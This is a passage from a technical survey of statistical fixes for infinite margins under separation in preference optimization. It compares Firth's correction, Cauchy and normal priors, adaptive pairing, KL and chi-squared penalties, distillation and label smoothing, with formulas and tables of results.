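With several coefficients, the correction still adds fractions of wins and losses, but the fractions differ between observations. Setting the slope of the penalized log-likelihood to zero gives

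$$\sum_i\Big[\,y_i-\pi_i + q_i\big(\tfrac12-\pi_i\big)\Big]x_i = 0, \qquad q_i = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_i^{\top}I(b)^{-1}x_i$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome, 0 or 1. The number $q_i$ is the observation's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the observation determines its own fitted value. Each observation contributes $q_i/2$ of an extra success and $q_i/2$ of an extra failure with the same predictors. Statisticians call such invented fractions pseudo-observations. Because the leverages depend on the fitted probabilities, software alternates between computing them and refitting the model. Kosmidis and Firth fitted 200 coefficients to 1,000 observations this way in under three seconds on a laptop.

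The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. The drug trial in which all ten treated patients recovered has two coefficients, and each group of ten has a total leverage of 1. Firth's correction therefore adds half a recovery and half a failure to each group. The drug coefficient becomes $\log(10.5/0.5) - \log(4.5/6.5) = 3.41$, an odds ratio of about 30.

Firth's correction also makes the gaps finite in the earlier example, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. It puts A 1.03 ahead of B, B 1.03 ahead of C and A 2.07 ahead of C. The leverages are about 0.75 for the first two contests and 0.5 for the third, whose result we would expect from the other two. They sum to 2, the number of free scores.

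The basketball model has 29 free scores and 262 games, so the average leverage is 0.11. Kosmidis and Firth's published calculations imply a leverage of about 0.09 for Philadelphia's loss to the Indiana Pacers. Firth's correction therefore adds roughly 0.04 of a win and 0.04 of a loss to that game, and similar fractions from the other games keep Philadelphia's score finite.

Preference data with a free margin for every pair and one label each are at the opposite extreme. There are as many coefficients as observations, so every leverage is 1 and every pair gains half a win and half a loss. The loss for one pair becomes

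$$-\tfrac32\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u) = 2\,\big[-0.75\log\sigma(u) - 0.25\log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

The bracket is the loss for label smoothing, which trains as if each label had a fixed probability epsilon of being wrong, with epsilon = 0.25. Firth's correction and label smoothing therefore have the same optimum, $u = \log 3$, or $h = 11$. For a pair with $n$ unanimous labels, the two methods have the same optimum when epsilon is $1/(2n+2)$, which is 4.5% for ten labels.

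In this extreme case the correction no longer removes the bias. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the single label gives $u = 1.10$ four times in five and $u = -1.10$ otherwise. The average is 0.66, less than half the true value of 1.39. Firth's theory assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as observations accumulate, but here each new pair adds a coefficient. *Bias in parametric estimation* (2013) describes growing numbers of parameters as an important direction for research. For intermediate cases, where the number of parameters is a fixed proportion of the number of observations, *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports that the correction appears to remove much of the bias.

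### Are predictions pulled too far towards one half?

Pseudo-observations succeed half the time, so they distort the average prediction when real successes are rare. Puhr and colleagues show this with 105 people in two groups:

| Group | Observed | Firth | FLIC | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 events | 5.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 people, 1 event | 20.0% | 25.0% | 22.8% | 16.8% |
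| Average over everyone | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Firth's correction overestimates the average risk by 12% here, and by up to 19% in simulations. Two modifications, FLIC and FLAC, restore the correct average. FLIC keeps all the corrected coefficients except the intercept, which it re-estimates by maximum likelihood. FLAC adds a predictor that marks the pseudo-observations, so that their artificial success rate does not shift the average for the real observations. FLIC reduced the typical error of individual predictions by up to 16%, and FLAC by up to 23%. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, predicted better than both in 44 of 45 scenarios.

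Preference data hardly have this problem with averages. If the order of the two responses is random, the first one wins about half the time, and adding pseudo-observations with the same success rate doesn't change the average. The model also has no intercept for FLIC to adjust. If the preferred response is always listed first, the observed success rate is 100%, which only infinite log-odds can match. Forcing the average prediction to match that rate would bring back the infinite estimates that separation causes.

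Individual predictions still move towards one half, but with one label per pair this may be an improvement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a second labeller would confirm a recorded preference about that often. From one label, Firth's correction predicts 75%, while maximum likelihood predicts 100%. The close match is luck, since the formula would give 75% even if labellers agreed 95% of the time. The match also does not extend to larger samples. If 84% of people preferred the more popular response in every pair, as the 73% figure would imply, Firth's prediction of 95.5% after ten unanimous labels would be too confident.

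### Random and adaptive pairing

The choice of which items to compare also matters. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) studies assessments in which judges compare students' work two pieces at a time and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. Some assessments pair pieces at random, while adaptive ones pair pieces that have done about equally well so far, because a close comparison is more informative than a predictable one.

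Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, with each item appearing once per round. They used three distributions of true scores, all with a standard deviation of 2, and two schedules, one random and the other a Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar numbers of wins. For each of the six combinations they simulated 1,000 assessments and fitted the scores with four penalties:

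- **Firth's correction.**
- **The epsilon-adjustment**, common in this field, which moves each item's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons.
- **The dummy item**, an imaginary average item against which every real item wins and loses a quarter of a comparison.
- **The alpha-adjustment**, which adds a small fraction of a win in each direction between every two items, including those that never met.

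Under random pairing, all four methods kept the bias small. Under the Swiss schedule, the estimates spread too far apart, with strong items rated too high and weak ones too low. Only the alpha-adjustment largely prevented this.

They found the same pattern in real judgments of 150 school essays. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated scores, first from an adaptive assessment, then from a random one and finally from a larger set that combines both with some further comparisons:

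| Penalty | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite value | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Epsilon-adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Alpha-adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Alpha-adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With the combined data, every penalty gives a spread between 1.24 and 1.45. Firth's correction gives a spread close to this range under random pairing, but almost three times too high under adaptive pairing.

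A method produces the same scores from a given set of results whether the pairing was random or adaptive, but the pairing affects which results are likely. When an adaptive schedule matches two strong essays, one of them has to win, and beating a strong opponent raises the winner's estimated score further. Many more rounds would correct this, but real assessments stop early.

Firth's derivation treats the list of comparisons as fixed and averages over their possible outcomes. Random pairing justifies this because the list contains no information about the scores. In an adaptive assessment, the list depends on earlier outcomes, so the average would have to cover every list that might have arisen. Hamilton and Tawn note that analysts generally cannot compute the required information matrix, and that in practice they use the one for the observed list.

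A second reason may be that Firth's correction adds pseudo-observations only to comparisons that took place, which in an adaptive assessment are mostly between essays of similar quality. The alpha-adjustment also adds comparisons between the strongest and weakest essays, which directly limits the distance between them.

Ordinary DPO data resemble the random case if a fixed model wrote all the responses before anyone judged them. But some developers train in rounds: the current policy writes new responses, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the labels. Earlier labels then influence which responses the judge compares next. As the policy improves, the two responses in a pair may also become closer in quality, as opponents do in a Swiss tournament. We should therefore not expect Firth's correction to remove the bias in such data. The estimates would still be finite, because the proof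 that they are finite holds for any fixed data set with full rank.

The parallel is incomplete because the same essays reappear in every round, while a language model rarely writes the same long response twice. Any bias would have to spread through parameters that responses share, and Hamilton and Tawn's simulations have none.

Their remedy is to simulate the assessment again from the estimated scores, keeping the first round of pairings but letting later pairings adapt to the simulated outcomes. They estimate the bias as the average error over 40 simulations and subtract it. This brought the bias close to zero whichever penalty they started from. For a language model, each simulation would require repeating the whole sequence of generation, judging and training.

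### Obstacles in a neural network

Firth's penalty is undefined for most language models. A network usually has far more parameters than there are preference pairs, so many changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the training margins. The information matrix is then singular, so its determinant is zero and the logarithm of the determinant is minus infinity at every parameter setting.

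Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification*, met this obstacle with image classifiers that had more features than training images. They replaced the determinant with the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. For a linear model with two classes and linearly independent observations, this product is

$$\prod_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i) \;\times\; \text{a constant that depends only on the predictors}$$

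Firth's correction adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information's determinant to the log-likelihood. When a linear model has more features than pairs, the repaired correction adds half a success and half a failure to every observation, as if each had its own free margin. This is equivalent to label smoothing with epsilon = 0.25.

This repair fails in a nonlinear network because the "constant" then changes with the parameters. The smallest example is a margin $u = ab$ with two parameters $a$ and $b$. The only non-zero eigenvalue of its information matrix is $n\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))(a^2+b^2)$, so the penalty contains the extra term $\tfrac12\log(a^2+b^2)$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the penalty. An optimizer could increase the penalized log-likelihood without limit by making $a$ larger and $b$ smaller while keeping $u$ fixed, so a finite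 estimate is no longer guaranteed.

Firth's correction is also hard to compute for large models. The information matrix of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. One can work with a smaller matrix that has a row for each pair, but filling it requires the gradient of every pair's margin with respect to all the parameters. The determinant also depends on all the pairs jointly, whereas language-model training relies on a loss that splits into small batches. The algorithms in *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* handle more observations than a computer can store, but that doesn't help with a billion parameters.

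It is also unclear which quantity the correction should make unbiased. Kosmidis notes that a bias-reduced estimate keeps its reduced bias only under linear transformations. The share of judges who chose the first response is already an unbiased estimate of the preference probability. Correcting that probability would change nothing, and ten wins out of ten would again give 100% and an infinite $u$. Statisticians correct on the log-odds scale because they interpret the coefficients as effects. Individual network weights have no such interpretation, so there is little reason to want them unbiased.

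### A linear reward head

These problems largely disappear if developers freeze the network and train only a linear reward head, which computes a weighted sum of the last layer's features. As shown earlier, this model is an exact logistic regression. With 4,096 features, its information matrix has about 17 million entries, which a computer can handle easily.

Because the leverages sum to the number of features, the strength of the correction depends on the number of pairs:

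| Preference pairs | Average leverage | Label smoothing at that leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 14.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 2.0% |

The correction thus has less effect as evidence accumulates, and it needs no tuning. It also adds larger pseudo-observations to pairs with unusual features. It would be most useful with few pairs. By Candès and Sur's formula, 4,096 features would probably separate 10,000 pairs labeled by judges who agree about 70% of the time, but not 100,000. Using the correction would produce a reward model with finite weights for reinforcement learning. DPO trains the network itself and would still face the obstacles above.

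The nearest precedent is Ghaffari and colleagues' work on small classifiers trained on features from frozen image networks. With 16 classes and up to 25 examples of each, their penalty generally improved accuracy by about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but changed it little for the smallest samples. A penalty on squared weights had almost no effect. They attribute the gain to bias reduction, and support this by showing that pulling predictions towards equal class probabilities works better than pulling them towards the actual class frequencies.

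That evidence does not distinguish the effect of bias reduction from that of smoothing because, as they acknowledge, their simplified penalty has the same formula as label smoothing. They also chose the penalty's strength by validation instead of using the value Firth's theory prescribes. They measured accuracy, whereas separation in preference data mainly affects the size of the margins.

A search of arXiv found no use of Firth's correction or the Jeffreys prior in reward modelling or DPO. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) trains a reward head on a language model's internal features, but it penalizes the squared distance of the model's parameters from their starting values. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is less closely related. It subtracts the standard deviation of each response's reward from the reward. In its standard form, with known standard deviations $s_w$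 and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta h + s_w - s_l)$. Like constrained preference optimization, this only shifts the DPO loss sideways and does not create a finite optimum.

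## What do weakly informative priors and reward penalties offer?

Firth's correction needs no assumption about how large an effect can plausibly be, whereas a Bayesian analyst states one in a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients chosen before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. Its peak, the posterior mode, maximizes the log-likelihood plus the log prior density, so we can read many penalties as priors and ask whether those priors are believable. A weakly informative prior rules out implausibly large effects and otherwise has little influence on the estimates.

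### A Cauchy prior with scale 2.5

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, proposed a default prior for routine use. They first put the inputs on a common scale by centring each at zero, keeping the two values of a binary input one unit apart, and giving every other input a standard deviation of 0.5. One unit of a numeric input then runs from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. Each coefficient gets an independent Cauchy prior centred at zero with scale 2.5, and the intercept gets a wider prior with scale 10.

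The reasoning starts from the log-odds scale. A change of 5 moves a probability from about 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and a single input rarely has a larger effect than that. The value 2.5 comes from an older device, adding half a success and half a failure to the data. For a single coefficient $t$, this multiplies the likelihood by

$$\frac{e^{t/2}}{1+e^{t}}$$

which is the same penalty that Firth's correction puts on a free margin. Its shape is close to a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom and scale 2.5. The t distributions resemble the normal curve but have heavier tails, and the Cauchy distribution is the member with one degree of freedom. Gelman and colleagues chose it because it allows an occasional very large coefficient. It allows quite a lot of them: 30% of its probability lies beyond ±5 and 16% beyond ±10, against 10% and 1% for the half success and half failure.

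In a survey of the 1964 US presidential election, no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, so maximum likelihood gives an infinite coefficient for that year. A weakly informative prior makes it finite and barely changes the estimates for the other elections from 1952 to 2000. In a study of HIV patients, R's standard function returned a coefficient of −20.99 with a standard error of 888.74, and the prior changed these to −6.74 and 1.22. The prior can also matter without separation. In an experiment that gave four doses of a toxin to twenty animals, it reduced the estimated effect of the dose from 10.2 to 5.4.

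### Testing the prior on 45 data sets

Gelman and colleagues also compared the predictive accuracy of different priors. They used five-fold cross-validation on 45 public data sets, ranging from 23 records of O-ring erosion to 8,124 records of mushrooms, and scored the predicted probabilities by logarithmic loss and squared error.

A Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75, rather than 2.5, did best on average. Maximum likelihood and the Jeffreys prior did so badly that their scores fell outside the published plots. Maximum likelihood would have done worse still if R had not stopped after a limited number of steps. The best prior varied between data sets. For classifying spam, it was a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.8, and for chess endgames, it was one with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.8.

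They still recommend 2.5 because they want a default to contain less information than analysts have. The test did not check the proposal's rule for numeric inputs, because they had converted all the predictors to zeros and ones. Most of these models also spread the signal over dozens of coefficients, while a preference pair with a free margin has a single coefficient that must represent the whole effect.

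### The running example under a prior

Take the pair whose preferred response won all $n$ comparisons, and put the prior directly on the logit margin $u$. At the posterior mode, the upward pull of the labels equals the downward pull of the prior:

$$n\,(1-\sigma(u)) = \frac{2u}{2.5^2+u^2}\ \text{(Cauchy)}, \qquad n\,(1-\sigma(u)) = \frac{u}{2.5^2}\ \text{(normal)}$$

The second equation is for a normal prior with standard deviation 2.5. Solving both numerically gives these values of $u$:

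| Unanimous comparisons $n$ | Cauchy, scale 2.5 | Normal, s.d. 2.5 | Firth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 3.21 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 5.84 | 4.85 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 | 8.43 | 6.82 | 7.60 |

With beta = 0.1, the log-ratio margin $h$ under the Cauchy prior is 9.8 after one label, 32 after ten and 84 after a thousand. All three methods give a finite limit that increases with the number of labels.

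The Cauchy prior shrinks estimates more than the normal prior does when the evidence is weak, and less when it is strong. Near zero, its pull toward zero is twice that of the normal prior. This pull peaks at $u = 2.5$ and then weakens, while the normal prior's keeps growing. The choice of scale matters most when labels are scarce. With a scale of 0.75, which gave the best predictions in cross-validation, a single label gives $u = 0.14$, a predicted preference of only 53%.

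### When the posterior mean does not exist

Bayesian software usually draws samples from the posterior and reports their average, which estimates the posterior mean rather than the mode. Under separation, that mean may not exist. In *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved that with independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has a posterior mean if and only if its predictor is not a "solitary separator". A solitary separator divides the outcomes at zero without any other predictor or the intercept.

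Under a Cauchy prior, a one-sided pair with a free margin $u$ has no posterior mean. Once $u$ is large, the likelihood is almost 1, so the posterior density falls only as fast as the prior, like $1/u^2$. The mean is the integral of $u$ times this density, which diverges because the integrand falls only like $1/u$. Adding more unanimous labels does not change this. Under the normal prior the mean always exists, and after one label it is 1.64. In ordinary regressions with a Cauchy prior, centring a predictor often removes the problem, because the predictor then needs the intercept to separate the outcomes. A preference model has no intercept, so this remedy is not available.

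Even when posterior means exist, they can be very large. Ghosh and colleagues analysed cardiac images with 22 binary features, using 80 patients to fit the model and 187 to test it. For one feature involved in separation, the posterior mean was 10.02 under Cauchy priors, 3.24 under t priors with seven degrees of freedom and 2.73 under normal priors. The Cauchy model misclassified 27.3% of the test patients and the normal model 25.1%, a small difference on a single data set. On diabetes data without separation, the priors gave almost identical predictions.

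"On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression" recommends normal priors for full Bayesian analysis under separation, but describes the posterior mode under Cauchy priors as a reasonable quick estimate. The posterior mean may not exist under Cauchy priors when the data are separated. That would matter mainly to developers who average over many sampled models, because preference training searches for a single best setting of the parameters, which corresponds to the mode.

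### An imaginary average opponent

In a Bradley–Terry model, analysts can express a prior as extra contests. Hamilton and Tawn's simulations add a dummy item with a score of zero and give every real item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against it. A chain of wins then connects every item to every other through the dummy, so Ford's condition always holds. Unlike Firth's correction, this method gives finite scores even to groups that were never compared with each other, but the gap between those groups then depends on the assumption that both are average.

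If two responses have been compared only with each other and the same one has won every time, their estimated rewards under this prior differ by 2.02 after one comparison and 3.95 after ten. At beta = 0.1, these differences correspond to log-ratio margins of about 20 and 40.

In DPO, an opponent with an implicit reward of zero would be a response whose probability has not changed since training began. The quarter-comparisons would therefore pull each response separately towards its reference probability, which a penalty on the margin does not do. In an earlier example, the log-probability of one response fell from −40 to −60 and that of the other from −38 to −158, yet the DPO loss was nearly zero. Their implicit rewards are −2 and −12, so the quarter-comparisons would add 3.56 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at the reference policy. This prior would therefore discourage likelihood displacement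 as well as large margins.

### Squared penalties, weight decay and an explicit KL term

In DPO, a normal prior on $u$ with a standard deviation of 2.5 becomes a penalty of $0.08\,u^2$ on the loss of each pair, or $0.0008\,h^2$ at beta = 0.1. The prior counts once per pair, however many labels the pair has. If the training code adds the penalty once per label, the optimum stays at $u = 1.32$ for any $n$ instead of rising with $n$. Both methods give the same result when each pair has one label.

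In a reward model, penalising the squared reward of each response also keeps the gap between the two rewards finite. Penalising the squared sum of the two rewards only centres them around zero, so the gap can still grow without limit.

Weight decay shrinks the network's weights a little at every step. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights, or to a normal prior on each weight. The penalized loss has a finite optimum even for a network, because the logistic loss is never negative and the penalty grows without limit as the weights do. But when developers train all the weights, decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards the reference policy, so strong decay damages the model. With LoRA, setting the added matrices to zero gives the reference policy, so the penalty makes more sense.

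A third option is to add a KL term to the DPO loss. Fisch and colleagues use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two policies in the opposite order from the penalty in RLHF. This version averages over responses from the reference policy, so it goes to infinity if the trained policy stops producing something that the reference produces. With weight $\gamma$ on this term, and estimating the divergence only from the responses in the preference data, they find that the optimal rejected probability for a given preferred probability satisfies

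$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}-1\right)$$

In their experiments, they raised $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training. At $\beta = 0.1$, this would lower the target for $h$ from 69 to 22.

The finite target depends heavily on how developers estimate the divergence. The exact KL term weights each response by its reference probability, which is tiny for a long text. If the rejected response has a reference log-probability of −38 and the policy can change every response freely, the exact term at $\gamma = 0.01$ gives an optimum near $h = 403$, which is finite but far beyond what training would reach.

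In Fisch and colleagues' analysis, the KL term acts on the rejected response as a penalty proportional to the margin. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *LatentCP-DPO* and get a similar penalty. They train a pilot policy with DPO, use held-out labels to measure how reliable its predictions are, and then train the final policy on unlabeled pairs. If only one outcome is plausible for a pair, the loss in that direction becomes $-\log\sigma(u) + \epsilon u$ for positive $u$. For $\epsilon$ below one half, this loss is minimized at a predicted preference of $1-\epsilon$. If both outcomes are plausible, the target margin is zero.

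For positive $u$, this loss is algebraically the same as label smoothing, which the next section covers. Its limit also stays fixed as evidence accumulates, and Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist no matter how many unlabelled pairs the policy trains on. Their main language-model tests used rankings of six responses instead of pairs. The method predicted pairwise preferences with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for DPO.

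### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal avoids the logistic loss when training the policy. They first train a reward model $r$ on the preference data and then fit the policy to its reward gaps. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $h$ the log-ratio margin of the first over the second, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $h$ equals the reward gap divided by beta. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1.4 higher, then the optimum is $h = 14$ at beta = 0.1, and further training leaves it there. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is also optimal for the RLHF objective with the same reward. The pairs need no labels, so developers can generate as many as they like.

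On a one-sided pair, then, the reward model's gap bounds the margin. But a reward model trained on separated labels has no finite optimum either, so its rewards are finite only because training stopped. In the experiments, the reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs each, about six passes over the 30,000 pairs. Distillation moves the problem to the reward model, where developers have the same extra controls as in RLHF. A reward model also pools evidence across similar pairs, so it can give a small or even reversed gap to a pair whose only label was a mistake.

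Because a single reward model may be unreliable, Fisch and colleagues extend the method to use several reward models. For each batch of examples, they train the policy towards the model whose reward gaps the policy already matches best, while the KL term keeps the policy near the reference policy. They intend the policy to do acceptably well under every plausible reward model.

They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They used one reward model, the oracle, to relabel all the pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies. In the oracle's labels, the longer summary won 61% of the pairs that clearly differed in length. From the relabelled data they built training sets in which the longer summary's win rate ranged from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with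 a squared one. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single distilled reward model did best. Adding only the KL term to DPO gave no improvement over the distillation methods.

The experiment supports distillation as a remedy for biased data, but it is weak evidence about separation because it measured the oracle's reward, not the size of the margins. Its setup may also favour distillation. The oracle and the other reward models all started from the same language model, PaLM 2 XS, so a new reward model may imitate the oracle more easily than it would imitate people.

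### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and add a chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\rho(y)-1)^2\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

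For the earlier policy that puts all its probability on a response with a reference log-probability of −40, the chi-squared divergence is about $10^{17}$, against a KL divergence of 40. Repeating the derivation of DPO with both penalties replaces $\log\rho$ by $\rho + \log\rho$. The loss of their method, χPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,(\rho_w + \log\rho_w) - \beta\,(\rho_l + \log\rho_l)\big]\Big)$$

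where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The clip cuts off values beyond $\pm 2R$, where $R$ is the largest reward that the developer considers possible.

To see which part bounds the margin, first remove the clip. What remains is an f-DPO loss, which keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, so the divergence alone gives no finite optimum. It does change how the policy reaches a given logit margin. The table shows the change in probability required at beta = 0.1 when only one of the two responses moves:

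| Logit margin | Preferred rises, DPO | Preferred rises, χPO | Rejected falls, DPO | Rejected falls, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 22,000 | × 8.8 | ÷ 22,000 | ÷ 8,100 |
| 2 | × 490 million | × 18 | ÷ 490 million | ÷ 180 million |
| 5 | × $5\times10^{21}$ | × 47 | ÷ $5\times10^{21}$ | ÷ $2\times10^{21}$ |

The added term greatly increases the effect of a small rise in the preferred response's probability, but it hardly changes the effect of a fall in the rejected one's. It multiplies the gradient on $\log\pi(y_w)$ by $1+\rho_w$ and the gradient on $\log\pi(y_l)$ by $1+\rho_l$, so once $\rho_w$ exceeds $\rho_l$, training favors raising the preferred response's probability over lowering the rejected one's. If both ratios fall close to zero, both factors approach 1 and the loss behaves like DPO.

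With the clip, the loss on a one-sided pair becomes flat at a logit margin of $2R$, so the pair stops increasing the margin. The finite optimum therefore comes from the clip, which would have the same effect in DPO. At $R = 1$ and beta = 0.1, clipped DPO would stop at $h = 20$. The limit is the same whether the pair has one label or a thousand. If other pairs push the margin past the limit, the clip does not bring it back down, because every larger margin gives the same loss.

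The paper's training details list a different clip, which limits the exponent when the software computes the ratio term but does not limit the logarithm. They give no value for $R$. If the experiments used only this clip, their loss had no finite optimum on one-sided pairs.

Huang and colleagues designed the divergence for a different problem, responses that the data barely cover. In one of their examples, a safe response with reward 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, so both may be missing from the data. A reward model can then swap their rewards. With $n = 10$ and beta = 0.1, a policy trained on the swapped rewards produces the worthless response 94% of the time under the KL penalty alone, but 26% of the time with the chi-squared term added. All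 the rewards here are finite, and the harm comes from how much a wrong reward changes the policy.

They compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the results against reference summaries, and the table gives average win rates over three runs:

| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
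| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

After one pass at the usual beta of 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. With longer training or a smaller beta, χPO performs far better than DPO. At beta = 0.05 it also stayed closer to the reference policy, though it still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes. Huang and colleagues also tuned two settings for χPO that DPO does not have, which may account for some of its advantage. The results show that changing the loss can prevent a collapse, but they do not separate the effect of the divergence from the effects of clipping and tuning.

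### Choosing the scale

An analyst can judge whether 5 is large for a regression coefficient, but not for a network weight, which has no interpretation of its own. The same penalty on weights can also imply different priors on the predictions. Suppose one model sets the margin directly, $u = w$, and another uses $u = ab$. In the first model, a penalty of $0.1\,w^2$ is a normal prior on the margin. In the second, the smallest value of $a^2 + b^2$ for a given margin is $2|u|$, so a penalty of $0.1\,(a^2+b^2)$ acts as $0.2\,|u|$, which corresponds to a prior with heavier tails. After ten unanimous labels, the fitted margin is 2.8 in the first model and 3.9 in the second.

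The logit margin is easier to reason about because it corresponds to a predicted preference. A prior on $u$ also implies how often two judges should agree, which developers can measure:

| Prior on $u$ | Implied agreement between two judges | Prediction from the mode after one label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, s.d. 2.5 | 74% | 79% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 80% | 73% |
| Cauchy, scale 0.75 | 65% | 53% |

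The normal prior implies an agreement rate close to the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers, so its scale is defensible for similar data. Ideally, the last column would match the middle one, since the agreement rate is the chance that a second judge confirms the first label. The match isn't exact because the last column uses only the mode of the posterior. Other tasks would need other scales, which developers could estimate by collecting several labels for a sample of pairs.

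A prior on $h$ is harder to set than one on $u$ because its scale depends on beta. The same belief about judges implies a standard deviation of 25 for $h$ at beta = 0.1 and 250 at beta = 0.01. Choosing a scale for either prior also requires judges who could have disagreed. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the larger model wrote every preferred response, so there is no rate of agreement to base the scale on.

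## What does label smoothing change?

Label smoothing changes the labels, whereas Firth's correction and priors add a penalty to the loss. With smoothing, the model trains as if each label had a fixed probability epsilon of being wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this for preference pairs in a 2023 note, calling it conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) restates that loss.

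If the label is right, the loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(u)$. If it is wrong, the other response should have won, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$. Conservative DPO weights the two by their probabilities:

$$L_\epsilon(u) = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-u) = -\log\sigma(u) + \epsilon u$$

The second form follows because $-\log\sigma(-u) = -\log\sigma(u) + u$. Smoothing therefore adds a linear penalty on the logit margin to the ordinary DPO loss. The slope is $\sigma(u) - (1-\epsilon)$, which is zero where the predicted preference equals $1-\epsilon$. On a one-sided pair with a free margin, the optimum is

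$$u = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

| Epsilon | Logit margin $u$ | Log-ratio margin $h$ at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4 |

If other pairs push the margin above this value, the slope of the loss turns positive and training lowers the margin again, whereas the clip in χPO does not lower it. Smoothing matters less in short runs. Ordinary DPO needs $ck = 10.2$ to reach $u = 2.20$, by the earlier formula for a free margin, and in a shorter run smoothing at epsilon = 0.1 only slows the margin's growth.

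The optimum is also finite when comparisons share parameters. Each comparison's loss now goes to infinity as its margin goes to plus or minus infinity, so a linear model with full-rank predictors has finite fitted coefficients for any set of labels. A network that can set every margin freely reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.325 per comparison at epsilon = 0.1, when all the margins equal 2.20. Likelihood displacement remains possible because the loss still depends only on the margin between the two responses.

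Statisticians had used the same device against separation. In *Robustness against separation and outliers in logistic regression* (2003), Peter Rousseeuw and Andreas Christmann proposed a "hidden" logistic regression, in which the recorded outcome is closely related to the true one but can differ from it. Their estimator replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range, and it exists even when the data are separated. They moved the labels by about one percentage point at most, much less than the 10% common in preference training.

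### One cap for every amount of evidence

With label smoothing, the loss for $n$ unanimous comparisons of a pair is $n$ times the loss for one, so its minimum is the same for any $n$. Smoothing with epsilon = 0.1 is equivalent to adding an eighth of a win and an eighth of a loss for every recorded comparison, so the amount of added data grows in proportion to the real data. Firth's correction adds half a win and half a loss to the pair, regardless of how many times judges compared it.

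At epsilon = 0.1, label smoothing and Firth's correction both give $h = 22$ for four unanimous labels. With more unanimous labels, $h$ keeps growing under Firth's correction or a normal prior but stays at 22 under smoothing.

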